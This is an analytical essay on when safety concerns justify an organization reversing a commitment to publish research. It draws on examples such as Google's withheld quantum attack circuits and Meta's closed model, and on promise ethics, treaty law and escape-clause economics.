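# When a safety reason justifies reversing an openness commitment

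## What an openness commitment is and what can be reversed

In March 2026, researchers at Google Quantum AI announced that a future quantum computer could break the elliptic curve cryptography protecting Bitcoin and many other systems with far fewer computing resources than earlier methods needed. They withheld the circuits, which are the step-by-step design of the attack, although the team had published its earlier attack designs in full. In *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026) explained that they made this change for safety, because hostile actors could use the details in an attack.

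An openness commitment is anything that leads people to expect an organization to publish its research, whether a pledge, a founding document, a licence or a settled practice. A reversal is a decision to withhold some or all of what people had come to expect. Reversals happen in AI, biology and cryptography, and organizations often explain them by the danger of publishing. Sometimes the danger is real, but sometimes the organization also stands to gain from secrecy. Outsiders cannot see the withheld material, so they have trouble telling which consideration led to the reversal. The two questions are therefore when a danger is reason enough to reverse a commitment, and how outsiders can tell a change of mind from an excuse.

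### Where the expectation comes from

Some openness commitments are much harder to reverse than others, and the European physics laboratory CERN has one of the hardest. Under Article II of CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953), the results of its work "shall be published or otherwise made generally available", and under Article X an amendment needs the written acceptance of every member state. Neither a director who thought a result too dangerous to publish nor a large majority of the governments could change the rule. Member states may withhold their own information on security grounds, but Article II contains no matching exception for the laboratory's results. An open-source licence is also hard to reverse because it gives rights to everyone who has a copy. A company can close its next version but usually cannot revoke the rights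 to versions it has already released.

An explicit pledge is weaker, because whoever made it can withdraw it. OpenAI told the US tax authority in 2016 that it would "regularly release its research results on its website" and share its software under open source licences, as the Associated Press reported in *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company*. This wording left OpenAI some discretion, because "regularly" doesn't specify how much it would release, and OpenAI also wrote that it intended to keep ownership of any intellectual property it developed.

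A settled practice can create an expectation without a written promise. Meta released a series of AI models for download, and developers built products on them. In April 2026, Meta launched a closed model, Muse Spark. Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026) called this a pivot from the company's earlier open-source strategy. The developers' reliance is what they invested or gave up because they expected the practice to continue, and it can be as large as reliance on a written pledge.

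The weakest source of an openness commitment is the norm of a whole field, which binds no particular organization. *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research* (Ovadya and Whittlestone, 2019) describes machine learning as having very strong norms of sharing data, algorithms, models and papers. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018) recall in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* that the US government adopted a presumption in 1985 that the products of fundamental research stay unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". A laboratory that never promised openness can still surprise people by departing from such a norm, but it is harder to accuse of breaking its word.

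An expectation can have several of these sources. Babbush and colleagues called full transparency the "gold standard" of their field and said their own team had "historically adhered" to it, so they departed from both their field's norm and their own practice.

### What can be open, and what people get from it

A research organization can publish its papers, code and data, and the security flaws it finds. An AI developer can also publish a model's weights, the numbers the model acquired in training, and anyone who downloads them can run the model on their own machines. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that most advanced models called "open source" are only open-weight, because their developers don't release the training data or pipeline. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sets out six levels of access to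 an AI system: fully closed, released in stages, hosted on the developer's servers, reachable through a programming interface, downloadable, and fully open with every component.

Anyone who accuses a company of reversing an openness commitment therefore has to specify which one. A company that stops releasing model weights but keeps publishing papers has reversed one commitment and kept another.

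One benefit of openness is that other people can check the work. The Google case showed this within about two weeks. Google had withheld the circuits and instead published a zero-knowledge proof, which shows cryptographically that a statement is true without revealing anything else about why it is true, along with the code behind it. The security firm Trail of Bits, in *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026), exploited bugs in that code to produce a "proof" of better circuits than Google's, without any advance in quantum computing. Google fixed the code, and its scientific claims stood. Outsiders found the bugs because they could read the code, which they could not do with the circuits.

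Openness also speeds up research. Open weights let groups with few resources replicate, study and build on existing systems, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and they widen the pool of people who test a model for vulnerabilities. Some research on what happens inside a model is impossible without the weights. Open models also help defenders, since a security team can run one on its own infrastructure instead of depending on a handful of closed providers. An older argument for openness concerns security flaws. Advocates of full disclosure hold that people who know about a flaw can protect themselves, and that publicity pushes the responsible company to fix it, as Babbush and Neven (2026) recount in *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*.

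Solaiman argues that when a few large companies control the most capable systems, they also gain influence over the direction of the field and over what the public hears about it.

How much all this weighs against the danger depends on the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says the benefits of open weights may outweigh the added risk for models "not capable enough to be dangerous". Tse and colleagues cite this judgement without that condition, which matters most for the frontier models their framework covers. One of the two organizations behind the framework, the Chinese company Z.AI, develops open models.

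### When true information does harm

The case for withholding rests on what the philosopher Nick Bostrom named an information hazard. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines it as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and causes harm or enables someone to cause it. Lies and errors also do harm, but they are a separate problem that can be remedied by correcting them.

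Bostrom classified these hazards by the kind of information that spreads. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without the details. For example, a capable team that learns that a fission bomb is possible can work out the rest. An attention hazard arises when someone draws attention to a potent possibility that was already public, so an adversary no longer has to search for it.

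These differences limit what a reversal can achieve. An organization that withholds a sequence addresses the data hazard. But if it also announces what it found and says the details are too dangerous to publish, it reveals the idea and draws attention to it. Bostrom warned that an adversary who notices an attempt to conceal a secret may conclude that the secret is worth having. Ovadya and Whittlestone add the product hazard, meaning finished software that a person with little skill can misuse. A laboratory that publishes its paper and withholds the software may stop that person but hardly slow a competent engineer.

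Much of the information in dispute comes from dual-use research, whose results can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. Lewis and colleagues see no clear line in biology between information that is useful only for harm and information that is safe to share. Explaining how a common drug works helps doctors, but it could also help someone alter a pathogen to resist the drug. Conversely, a frightening result may prompt researchers to develop a defence. Organizations therefore have to judge case by case, which leaves room for honest mistakes and pretexts.

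### Ways of holding back

An organization that decides against immediate, full publication still has several options. From mildest to strongest they run roughly like this:

1. Delay. The organization publishes everything, but later. Security researchers do this routinely in coordinated disclosure: they tell those who can fix a flaw first, and the public after a set delay, typically a few months for ordinary software. An organization can also wait for an event, such as the moment when somebody else replicates the result.
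2. Staged release. The organization publishes in steps and checks for misuse after each. OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months in 2019. An expert whom the researchers behind *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) interviewed suggested starting with papers, moving on to hosted access, and releasing the weights at the end. The steps do not always hold. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service first, and the weights leaked 12 days later.
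3. Redaction. The organization publishes the finding without the part that would let others use it, as Google did with its circuits. Readers then have a claim that they cannot fully check.
4. Access for vetted users. Approved people receive the material, or use it through an interface that the developer controls. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes the use of such interfaces, known as structured access, as a way for the developer to enforce rules, monitor use and revoke it. Approved users who can download the material may pass it on, and the organization decides who gets in, which is a form of power in itself.
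5. Full withholding. Outsiders receive nothing that the commitment covered. Muse Spark belongs here. People can use it through Meta's chatbot, but they cannot download the model or inspect its design.

The order is only rough. A delay with no end date can deprive outsiders of more than redacting a single table does, and vetted access that admits every serious researcher may deprive them of very little.

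### Publication cannot be undone

All these options are attractive because the organization can still publish later, whereas it cannot undo publication. Tse and colleagues stress that a developer can open a closed model at any time, but nobody can close it again afterward. If a closed model proves hazardous, the developer can patch or withdraw it. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b has more than 3 million downloads a month, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), and OpenAI cannot recall those copies. Ovadya and Whittlestone describe an "access ratchet", in which access to a technology becomes largely irreversible once it is easy to use and has proved useful to people who misuse it.

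This leads to a serious argument for caution. An organization that is unsure about a hazard can wait and still publish later, but once it publishes, it can no longer choose to withhold. The argument would be decisive if waiting had no downsides.

But waiting also does harm, and some of that harm is permanent. Defences that outside researchers could have built during the years of secrecy come late or never. People who don't know about a danger can stumble into it, and secrecy can hamper the response to an emergency, as Lewis and colleagues note. Making exceptions also weakens the norm itself. Bostrom, who did more than most to get information hazards taken seriously, thought that perhaps the strongest reason for an uncompromising commitment to free inquiry was itself an information hazard, namely that people who permit themselves convenient exceptions endanger already fragile norms of truth-seeking.

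Withholding is also harder to reverse in practice than in principle. Somebody inside the organization has to reopen the question, and without a deadline or an outside reviewer, nobody may have a reason to. The people best placed to argue that the danger has passed often cannot see the material. The organization also gets used to whatever advantage the secret brings. Solaiman looked at prominent systems from 2018 to 2022 and found that developers closed or limited access to language models more often after GPT-2's staged release than before it. That release may not have caused the trend, since models also became more powerful and more valuable in those years.

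Sometimes a secret does not last, and the organization has given up openness for little benefit. Craig Gidney, who worked on the Google paper, reported in *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (2026) that a researcher in France had constructed circuits that needed similar resources about two months after the announcement. Gidney concluded, "We should just publish openly."

The asymmetry alone would also count against publishing anything, because even harmless publications are irreversible. It becomes a stronger reason to withhold something only as the hazard grows, and in particular the marginal risk, which is the harm that publication adds to what would happen anyway with existing knowledge and tools.

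### Motive and justification

A reversal is principled updating if the organization made it because of evidence about harm and would have made it without any private gain. It is opportunistic if the organization made it for private gain and justified it on safety grounds. The two can look identical from outside. Solaiman lists competition, intellectual property and misuse together among the reasons developers withhold training code and technical papers. Real organizations usually have more than one reason, so the definition of principled updating depends on what the organization would have done if it had gained nothing from secrecy.

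Whether the reversal was right depends instead on whether the harm expected from publishing, given the evidence at the time, outweighed the disadvantages of withholding, including those for people who had relied on the commitment. A company that closes a model purely to protect its revenue has a bad motive, but the reversal is still justified if the model would have given substantial help to someone building a biological weapon.

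Withholding information can also increase risk. In 2013, scientists who believed they had found a new type of botulinum toxin that no existing antitoxin could neutralize published their findings without the genetic sequence. Lewis and colleagues consider this an attempt to act responsibly that may have increased the risk by limiting how many groups could work on a treatment. When other laboratories eventually received the bacterium, their tests contradicted the claim about antitoxins.

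Motive still matters to most outsiders because they cannot examine the hazard themselves. The organization is withholding what they would need to look at, so they have to decide how far to trust its word. Someone who can examine the hazard directly has little need to know why the organization acted.

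## How far a public commitment still binds when circumstances change

An organization that withholds research for safety often argues that circumstances have changed since it promised to publish. Philosophers and international lawyers have long studied this excuse. W. D. Ross observed in *The Right and the Good* (1930) that almost all moralists except Kant think it is sometimes right to break a promise. The dispute is over how strong the reason must be and what the promisor still owes afterward.

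### Ross: a duty that stronger duties can outweigh

Ross called promise-keeping a prima facie duty, meaning that it settles what someone ought to do unless a stronger duty conflicts with it. Someone who has promised to meet a friend for a trivial purpose should miss the meeting to help the victims of an accident. But Ross thought a promise should still be kept when breaking it would do only slightly more good, such as 1,001 units for somebody else instead of 1,000 for the promisee.

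In a later chapter, *The Obligation to Fulfil Promises* (1939), Ross treated a promised benefit as n times as binding as the same benefit without a promise, where n is always greater than 1. A person may break the promise only if the alternative does more than n times as much good. If n were 5, the alternative to a promised 1,000 units of good would have to be worth more than 5,000. Ross did not think anyone could put a definite number on n, but he thought a promise binds more if it is explicit, repeated or recent. OpenAI's written statement to the tax authority therefore has more force than a norm of the field. Ross also recognized implicit promises, in which someone deliberately creates an expectation without stating it. Meta's open releases amounted to an implicit promise if Meta meant developers to count on more of them.

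Ross considered the duty not to injure people stricter than the duty to benefit them, so danger to others can outweigh even an explicit pledge. Publishing a weapon's design is closer to injuring people than to failing to help them, though it is not a clear case of injury because someone else has to build and use the weapon.

An organization might argue that every pledge to publish has an unspoken exception for dangerous material. Ross accepted that promises can have unspoken conditions. If a musician promises to put a new string on a friend's violin, and the friend is dying when the time comes, the promise lapses. His test was whether the promisee would have accepted the condition if the promisor had stated it at the start, and he warned against conditions that the promisor invents afterward in his own interest. Few donors to a laboratory would have objected to "we will not publish instructions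 for a weapon", but many would probably have objected to "we will stop publishing once our work becomes valuable". It is less clear whether they would have accepted "we will stop when we alone judge it dangerous".

Ross thought a promise stops binding altogether if it becomes impossible to keep or the promisee no longer wants it kept. In other cases, a stronger duty can only override it. A public pledge has thousands of promisees, who are unlikely to all stop wanting what the organization promised. A safety reason will therefore usually override the pledge without cancelling it, so the organization still owes them something.

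### Scanlon: the assurance that a promise gives

Thomas Scanlon based the duty on assurance. His Principle F, from *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), is roughly that A must do what A has deliberately led B to expect if A knew that B wanted assurance of it, A acted in order to give that assurance, and both of them knew all this. The duty holds unless B consents to A's not doing it or A has a special justification.

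The lecture notes for Pomona College's *Hume, Kant, & Nietzsche* (2023) discuss Scanlon's example of a man who asks someone to promise not to tell an embarrassing story about him. The man would have done nothing differently without the promise, but he is still entitled to have the other person keep it. The notes add that Principle F requires A to do what B expects, whereas Scanlon's other principles allow A to warn B instead. Under this distinction, a company that merely let people expect more releases may be able to meet its duty by warning them in good time, but a company that assured them of more releases has to deliver them or justify its failure to do so.

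Scanlon's Principle F is awkward to apply to the public because it requires the promisor to know that the promisee wants the assurance, a requirement Roth highlights in *Intention, Expectation, and Promissory Obligation*. An organization can know this about the donors and recruits it is trying to win over, but hardly about a stranger who reads its website years later. The principle therefore best protects people close to the organization. Even among them, one donor's consent does not release the organization from its promise to the others, so it has to rely on a special justification. Grave danger to outsiders is an obvious candidate.

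The theory also has a problem with organizations that nobody trusts. Niko Kolodny and R. Jay Wallace argued that Scanlon's account is circular, since a promise assures people because they think it binds, but on his account it binds only because it assures them. Encarnacion (2024), in *Reviving the Assurance Conception of Promising*, defends Scanlon against this charge but objects that his theory wrongly implies that some people cannot make binding promises. A company that has broken several pledges might be in that position. If nobody believes its next pledge, the pledge assures nobody, and Principle F would let the company ignore it, even though a bad reputation should not make promises easier to break.

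### Sidgwick: promisees who cannot give release

In *The Methods of Ethics*, the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick thought nearly everyone would agree that a promisee should release the promisor if keeping the promise would have very different effects from those the parties foresaw. If the promisee refuses, some people think the promise still binds, while others think every promise assumes that circumstances will stay substantially the same. Sidgwick noted that the second view makes the duty to keep promises much less definite.

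It is harder to decide whether a promise still binds when the promisee is dead or out of reach, because nobody else can release the promisor. Sidgwick thought most people would try to do what the promisee would have wanted, but would disagree about what that was. The public is similarly hard to ask for release. CERN can change its commitments more easily because its member states can meet and amend its convention. Other organizations can at least ask the donors and users they can reach.

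However, those people cannot consent on behalf of everyone else. Sidgwick reported general agreement that "no promise can make it right to inflict harm on any one", because a promise cannot cancel a prior obligation. He found it harder to say what to do when the promisor comes to believe that the promised thing would harm the promisee, who still wants it. Nobody should hand over poison, but Sidgwick found no clear rule for less extreme cases. Disputes over open models can take this form when a developer decides that a model is dangerous and the programmers who want it think the developer is exaggerating. Those programmers can accept a risk to themselves, but they cannot accept it for strangers.

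Sidgwick also asked what someone owes to people whose expectations he never meant to create. He called this a duty of justice more than of good faith. His account fits the case of an organization that published for years without promising to continue.

Sidgwick concluded that common sense was "clearly divided" about whether a promise still binds when circumstances change, and he took such divisions as evidence against treating promise-keeping as a self-evident principle. Hurka (2014) argues that many of the flaws in Sidgwick's critique arise because he lacked Ross's later concept of a prima facie duty. With that concept, people can be sure that a promise counts for something and still disagree about whether it outweighs a particular danger.

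### Who relied on the commitment

Reversing a commitment does more harm when people have relied on it, because they have taken risks and made sacrifices they would otherwise have avoided. Reliance is the best guide to who has lost what, but it doesn't fully explain the duty to keep a promise. Ross discussed an attempt to explain the whole duty by reliance and rejected it, because a promise binds even when the promisee would lose no more from a breach than somebody else would gain.

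Donors gave money that they could have given to another laboratory. One of them, Elon Musk, sued over OpenAI's founding promises. Some staff took lower pay to work in the open, and perhaps gave up years of a career. Developers built products on a model and now have to rebuild them or stay with an ageing version. Researchers who shared their own data or code because they expected the same in return may have lost their lead to an organization that no longer shares. Ross would add that the organization has a duty of gratitude to these researchers, because it accepted a service from them.

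These losses count for less if people expected more than they had reason to. Neither OpenAI's loose wording nor an open licence for one version justifies relying on every later release being open. People also have a weaker complaint if they began relying on a commitment after the organization said it might change.

### Article 62, condition by condition

International law has a more exact rule for treaties. Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) lets a state cite changed circumstances as a reason to leave a treaty, but only under strict conditions:

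1. The change is fundamental, compared with the circumstances when the states concluded the treaty. For a laboratory, a great increase in what its models can do might qualify. A new chief executive who dislikes openness would not.
2. The parties did not foresee it. Bostrom published his work on information hazards in 2011, so an AI laboratory founded later can hardly claim that nobody foresaw any danger in publishing. It may still have failed to foresee a particular danger.
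3. The original circumstances were an essential basis of the parties' consent. A laboratory would have to show that it made the pledge because it believed its results were safe to publish, which is more than showing that they were safe at the time.
4. The change radically transforms the extent of the obligations still to be performed. This condition fits openness badly. Uploading a dangerous file takes no more effort than uploading a harmless one, and what has changed is the effect on other people.
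5. The change does not result from a breach by the state that cites it. By analogy, a laboratory could not cite a danger that it created by skipping safety work it had promised to do.

The article also excludes treaties that establish a boundary. A state that meets the conditions may suspend the treaty instead of ending it. Suspension is often the better model for a laboratory whose safety concern may be temporary.

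### The Danube dams

Hungary tried to use this rule, among others, in the International Court of Justice's *Case Concerning the Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros Project* (1997). In a 1977 treaty, Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed to build a joint system of dams and locks on the Danube. A power plant at Gabčíkovo, in Czechoslovakia, would run mainly during peak demand, and a dam downstream at Nagymaros, in Hungary, would even out the flow. Hungary suspended its work at Nagymaros in May 1989, and later abandoned both that work and its share of the work upstream. It feared that the project would destroy the floodplain's wildlife and damage the wells that supplied two-thirds of Budapest's water. In May 1992 Hungary announced that it was terminating the treaty. That October, Czechoslovakia diverted most of the river using a substitute dam it had built on its own territory.

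To justify stopping work, Hungary pleaded necessity, which can excuse a state for breaking an obligation. The state must have had no other means of protecting an essential interest against a grave and imminent peril, and must not have helped bring the situation about. It must also not have seriously impaired an essential interest of the other state, a point the Court did not need to decide. The Court readily accepted that Hungary's natural environment was an essential interest, but rejected the plea for three reasons:

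- Hungary had not established the peril. The Court held that "mere apprehension" was not enough. A distant peril could count as imminent, but only if it was already certain and inevitable. A committee of Hungary's own Academy of Sciences had reported in June 1989 that it could not yet evaluate the environmental impacts.
- Hungary had other means. It could have discharged gravel into the river to counter erosion, or purified river water for Budapest. The higher cost did not matter.
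- Hungary had contributed to the situation. It had signed the treaty after many scientific studies, and in 1989 it had asked for the work to go faster, only three months before suspending it.

Hungary cited changes in politics, the project's profitability, environmental knowledge and environmental law to justify ending the treaty. The Court found that the political conditions of 1977 were not an essential basis of an agreement about energy, floods and navigation, and that profitability had not fallen far enough to transform the obligations. It did not consider the new environmental knowledge and law "completely unforeseen". The treaty already contained articles on water quality and nature under which Hungary could have negotiated changes to the project to address its concerns.

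The Court rejected Hungary's suspension of work by fourteen votes to one and its termination of the treaty by eleven to four. But it told both states to assess the environmental risks by current standards, and it stressed prevention because damage to the environment is often irreversible. It also did not order Hungary to build Nagymaros, which no longer had a purpose. The treaty still bound both states, but the new knowledge changed how they had to carry it out.

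### How far the analogy carries

A public pledge is legally closer to a state's unilateral declaration than to a treaty, because it comes from one side and is not an exchange. The International Law Commission (2006), a United Nations body, adopted principles for declarations by which a state binds itself, such as France's announcements in 1974 that it would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. A state can address such a declaration to the whole international community. The declaration creates obligations only if its terms are clear and specific, and if their scope is in doubt, they should be read narrowly. The state may not revoke it arbitrarily. To judge whether a revocation is arbitrary, the Commission considers any terms the declaration contains on revocation, how far others have relied on it, and how far circumstances have fundamentally changed.

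These principles do not apply to companies or laboratories, but they suit a public pledge better than Article 62 does. Fundamental change is one consideration among several, and the more people have relied on a pledge, the stronger the case for reversing it must be.

The people at risk are also different. Hungary feared mainly for its own land and its capital's water, and it had agreed to the project, whereas the people a published pathogen might kill have not agreed to anything. This weakens the requirement that the danger be unforeseen. A laboratory that should have seen the danger when it made its pledge promised carelessly and owes more to those who relied on it. But it still should not publish, because its carelessness does not reduce the danger to others.

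The Court's requirement that the peril be established is too strict for publication. The two states had not yet settled how they would run the Danube power plant, and they could have limited its operation if the damage proved serious. A laboratory cannot limit a paper in this way after publishing it, so if it waits until the harm is certain, it may already have published. The requirement that there be no other means of averting the peril suits publication much better. A laboratory that could remove the danger by redacting one table has no safety reason to withhold the whole paper.

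The Court also held that a state is not the sole judge of whether the conditions for necessity are met, and both sides submitted large amounts of scientific evidence. This counts against a laboratory that withholds its results, because it usually judges its own case on evidence that nobody else can see. If a laboratory may act without being certain, it has even more reason to let an outsider check its judgement.

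### What the organization still owes

Ross thought that someone who rightly breaks a promise should feel compunction and must make it up to the promisee somehow. International law is similar when a state breaks a treaty out of necessity. In the Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros case, Hungary conceded that even a valid plea of necessity would not free it from compensating Czechoslovakia, and the International Court of Justice added that the duty to comply with a treaty resumes as soon as the necessity ends.

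An organization that reverses an openness commitment should explain why. Under Article 65 of the Vienna Convention, a state that wants to leave a treaty must tell the other parties what it proposes to do and why. An organization can likewise specify which commitment it is setting aside, what kind of harm it fears, and what would lead it to publish after all. If a full explanation would be hazardous, the organization can show the evidence to reviewers who agree to keep the evidence secret.

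A laboratory that reverses an openness commitment also owes notice. Article 65 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties normally gives the other parties at least three months to object, except in cases of special urgency. Hungary gave six days, and the International Court of Justice found its termination premature, mainly because Czechoslovakia had not yet broken the treaty. A laboratory that discovers something dangerous can withhold it at once, but ending a general practice of publication doesn't have the same urgency. Early notice of that change lets developers and recruits stop relying on the practice.

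How the organization can make amends depends on what each group lost. It can maintain its last open version for a time or help developers move to an alternative. It can give vetted access to researchers who contributed data, and offer to return unspent donations. It cannot give staff back the years they worked, but if it profits from the work it withheld, it can afford to pay them some compensation.

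Finally, the organization should publish once the danger no longer justifies secrecy. Google's circuits may have reached that point when the French ones appeared, though that depends partly on whether attackers could get the French circuits.

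## Why organizations bind themselves in advance, and how exceptions can be built in

A laboratory that never promised to publish can keep a result secret without owing anyone an explanation. Laboratories still make the promise because it attracts people and money. Much of that benefit comes early, before they have any results they would rather keep secret.

### A promise that pays at the start

Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, studied "time-inconsistent" government plans, which are best when announced but stop being best once people have acted on them. For example, a government promises patents because it wants inventions. Once an invention exists, the public would gain more if anyone could copy it, so a government that decided afresh each time would refuse the patent. Inventors would expect this and invent less.

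A laboratory that promises openness can have the same problem. Suppose the promise brings it recruits and trust worth 50, and publishing later reduces that by 30 because rivals use its results. If it keeps the promise, it ends up with 20. Once the recruits have arrived, it would do better to stop publishing and keep the 50. But if recruits foresee this, they won't come, and the laboratory gets nothing. It would have been better off if it had made itself unable to stop publishing.

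Less freedom helps here because the laboratory is dealing with people who act on what they expect it to do. Money and Banking's *Time Consistency* explains that economic policy is not a "game against nature". An inventor or a recruit may change course because of what a government plans for next year, which a storm cannot do.

The laboratory in this example wanted to close only because it already had its recruits. It had discovered no danger. Outsiders should therefore expect some laboratories to reverse their commitments even if all their results are harmless.

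A laboratory can bind itself by giving other people rights, as an open-source licence does, or by requiring other people's consent for amendments, as CERN's convention does. If it doesn't yet know what its work will lead to, it can instead publish for a few years without promising anything and make the promise later. Waiting leaves it free to change its policy, but recruits who want assurance now may go elsewhere.

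A laboratory would be reckless to promise to publish everything, since it would then have to publish even a weapon's design. But a pledge to publish "whenever we think it best" commits it to nothing it wouldn't do anyway. An exception clause is a compromise that states in advance the conditions under which the laboratory may set its commitment aside.

### Reconsidering under pressure

Individuals also bind themselves against their later wishes. The philosopher Richard Holton defines weakness of will as unreasonably revising a resolution because of the inclinations it should have defeated, according to a review of his book *Willing, Wanting, Waiting* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. Someone who resolves to run every morning expects to want to stay in bed, so that desire is no reason to reopen the question, though a broken ankle is.

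Holton also thinks that temptation often changes people's judgement as well as their desires. The runner who stays in bed may sincerely believe that a rest day would be healthier. Similarly, managers with a valuable unpublished model may sincerely find its dangers more convincing than they would have a year earlier. On Holton's account, a reversal can be sincere but unreasonable.

To judge whether reversing an openness commitment is justified, outsiders need to know which pressures the organization expected when it made the commitment. If its founders promised openness because they feared that commercial rivalry would push them toward secrecy, a reversal soon after a rival catches up is suspect, much more so than one soon after an experiment shows that a model helps novices make a pathogen. But in AI, commercial and safety reasons for secrecy often arise together, because the abilities that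 make a model dangerous also make it valuable.

A laboratory that reconsiders its commitment under temptation can still reach the right answer. But Holton's account is a reason to distrust its judgement, and so to ask someone without the same temptation to decide.

Holton treats a resolution as a pair of intentions, one to do something and another not to let temptation change that. *Reconsidering Resolutions* (Liberman, 2016) argues that the second intention is just as open to temptation as the first, so resolutions cannot work as Holton intends. The objection applies fully to a board that pledges to publish and adds a rule against revisiting the pledge, since the same board can repeal the rule by the same vote.

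An organization can answer the objection more easily than a person can, because it can give an outsider the power to reconsider the commitment. It can also reduce its temptation to abandon openness. A laboratory with no product to sell gains less from secrecy, although it may still want prestige or a lead over its rivals.

### What an exception should cost

Governments have long put exceptions in their trade agreements. The United States and Mexico included one in 1942 that let either government withdraw a tariff concession if the resulting imports seriously injured its own producers. *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (Rosendorff and Milner, 2001) models such clauses in a setting where governments repeatedly set trade barriers without knowing how much political pressure they will face at home. A clause lets a government deviate temporarily if it accepts a penalty that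 the parties agreed beforehand.

"The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions: Uncertainty and Escape" (Rosendorff and Milner, 2001) finds that agreements last longer and are easier to reach when they include an escape clause, which lets a government temporarily suspend its obligations in exchange for a penalty agreed in advance. If the penalty is too small, governments use the clause so often that the agreement achieves little. If it is too large, they break the agreement instead.

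Economists have applied similar reasoning to central banks. A government appoints a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the government does, but keeps the power to dismiss the banker if it accepts some harm to itself. The banker keeps inflation low in ordinary times but gives way to the government in an extreme crisis, knowing that it would otherwise accept that harm and dismiss the banker.

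A simple version for openness needs three quantities. Let h be the hazard of publishing, b the organization's private gain from closing, and c the cost to it of using the exception. If the organization counts harm to others as fully as its own gains, it reverses when

h + b > c.

Suppose withholding a result would deprive outsiders of 60 in research, scrutiny and plans that relied on publication. The organization should then withhold only if the harm this prevents, h, is above 60. If its private gain from withholding, b, is 30 and using the exception carries no penalty, it withholds even a harmless result, because 0 + 30 is more than 0. The exception should therefore carry a penalty of 90, with 60 to make the organization take account of what outsiders lose and 30 to cancel its private gain.

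Outsiders who set the cost have to guess b, and they may guess too low or too high. If they guess 10, they set c at 70. If b is actually 30, the organization reverses once h reaches 40, and it withholds results with hazards between 40 and 60 that it should publish. If they guess 30, they set c at 90. If b is actually 0, the organization publishes results with hazards between 60 and 90 that it should withhold.

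| Real b | c | Withholds when h is above | Mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 90 | 60 | None |
| 30 | 70 | 40 | Withholds at hazards from 40 to 60 |
| 0 | 90 | 90 | Publishes at hazards from 60 to 90 |

The mistake in the last row may be worse than the one above it, because nobody can undo publication. The organization with the best motives is also the one that makes it, since a penalty large enough to keep a greedy laboratory from breaking its commitment leads a disinterested one to publish something dangerous.

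The model also assumes that the organization cares fully about harm to others. If it counts only half of that harm, a cost of 90 stops it from withholding until h exceeds 120, since half of 120 plus the private gain of 30 is 90. For a callous laboratory to withhold at the same level of harm as a conscientious one with the same private gain, its exception must therefore carry a lower cost, which complicates using high costs to discipline bad actors.

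### When outsiders cannot see the private gain

The uncertainty about b is a familiar problem in trade. Bagwell and Staiger (2005), in *Enforcement, Private Political Pressure, and the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade*, considered agreements between governments when each knows more than the others about the political pressure it faces. A government under mild pressure can claim that the pressure is severe, much as a laboratory with a mildly hazardous result can exaggerate the hazard.

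One way to discourage overuse of an exception is to limit how often it can be used. Under the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Safeguards, a country that has used emergency protection for a product must wait before using it for that product again, which discourages the country from using it when there is little need. Such limits work less well for openness commitments, because a laboratory that has used up its exceptions might then discover something far more dangerous.

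An organization could instead agree to give up whatever it earns from the withheld work. If the penalty for using the exception is 60 plus the actual gain, b, the organization reverses when h is above 60, regardless of b. An auditor could estimate the revenue from a closed model, but prestige and a lead in research are harder to measure and hand over.

The clause can also require proof of the hazard. If a trusted reviewer examines the material and confirms that h is above 60, nobody needs to know b or set a price. This works only if the reviewer has the expertise and can keep the material secret. The clause has to rely less on cost when the hazard is easier to verify.

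Whichever remedy an organization chooses, it works only if someone notices that the organization has used the exception. If a laboratory never mentions a discovery, its reputation doesn't suffer, because nobody knows there was anything to publish. An exception also does little to restrain an organization that can use it without consequences. In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI warned that safety concerns would reduce its publishing, but it set no consequences for using that exception.

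### Project Zero's deadlines

Project Zero, a team of security researchers at Google, looks for unknown flaws in software made by Google and other companies, and has committed to coordinated disclosure with fixed deadlines. Under its policy, developers have 90 days to release a fix, and Project Zero publishes the technical details 30 days after the fix is available (Google Project Zero, 2019). If a developer releases a fix on day 40, Project Zero publishes on day 70. If the developer has released nothing by day 90, Project Zero normally publishes anyway.

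The policy has several exceptions:

- If the developer expects to release a fix within 14 days after the deadline, Project Zero "may offer an extension".
- Project Zero can publish earlier if the developer agrees, for instance to coincide with an official security bulletin or because the details are already public.
- If attackers are already exploiting the flaw, the developer has only 7 days. Willis (2021), who announced the extra 30 days for users to install fixes, applied them to these urgent cases too, provided that the developer meets the deadline.

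Disclosure deadlines exist because secrecy protects users less than it seems to. Google (2015) argued that attackers invest considerably more than defenders in finding flaws, so advanced attackers often already know about the flaws Project Zero finds in important products. It described its 90-day deadline as middle-of-the-road, and another disclosure programme, ZDI, allowed 120 days.

The deadlines remove the need to estimate h and b in each case. Project Zero doesn't have to show that a flaw is dangerous enough to keep secret, and nobody has to work out what Google would gain from embarrassing a competitor or protecting its own products. The deadlines are crude, since a trivial flaw and a serious one can get the same 90 days, but outsiders can check whether Project Zero keeps to them and compare how it treats different companies.

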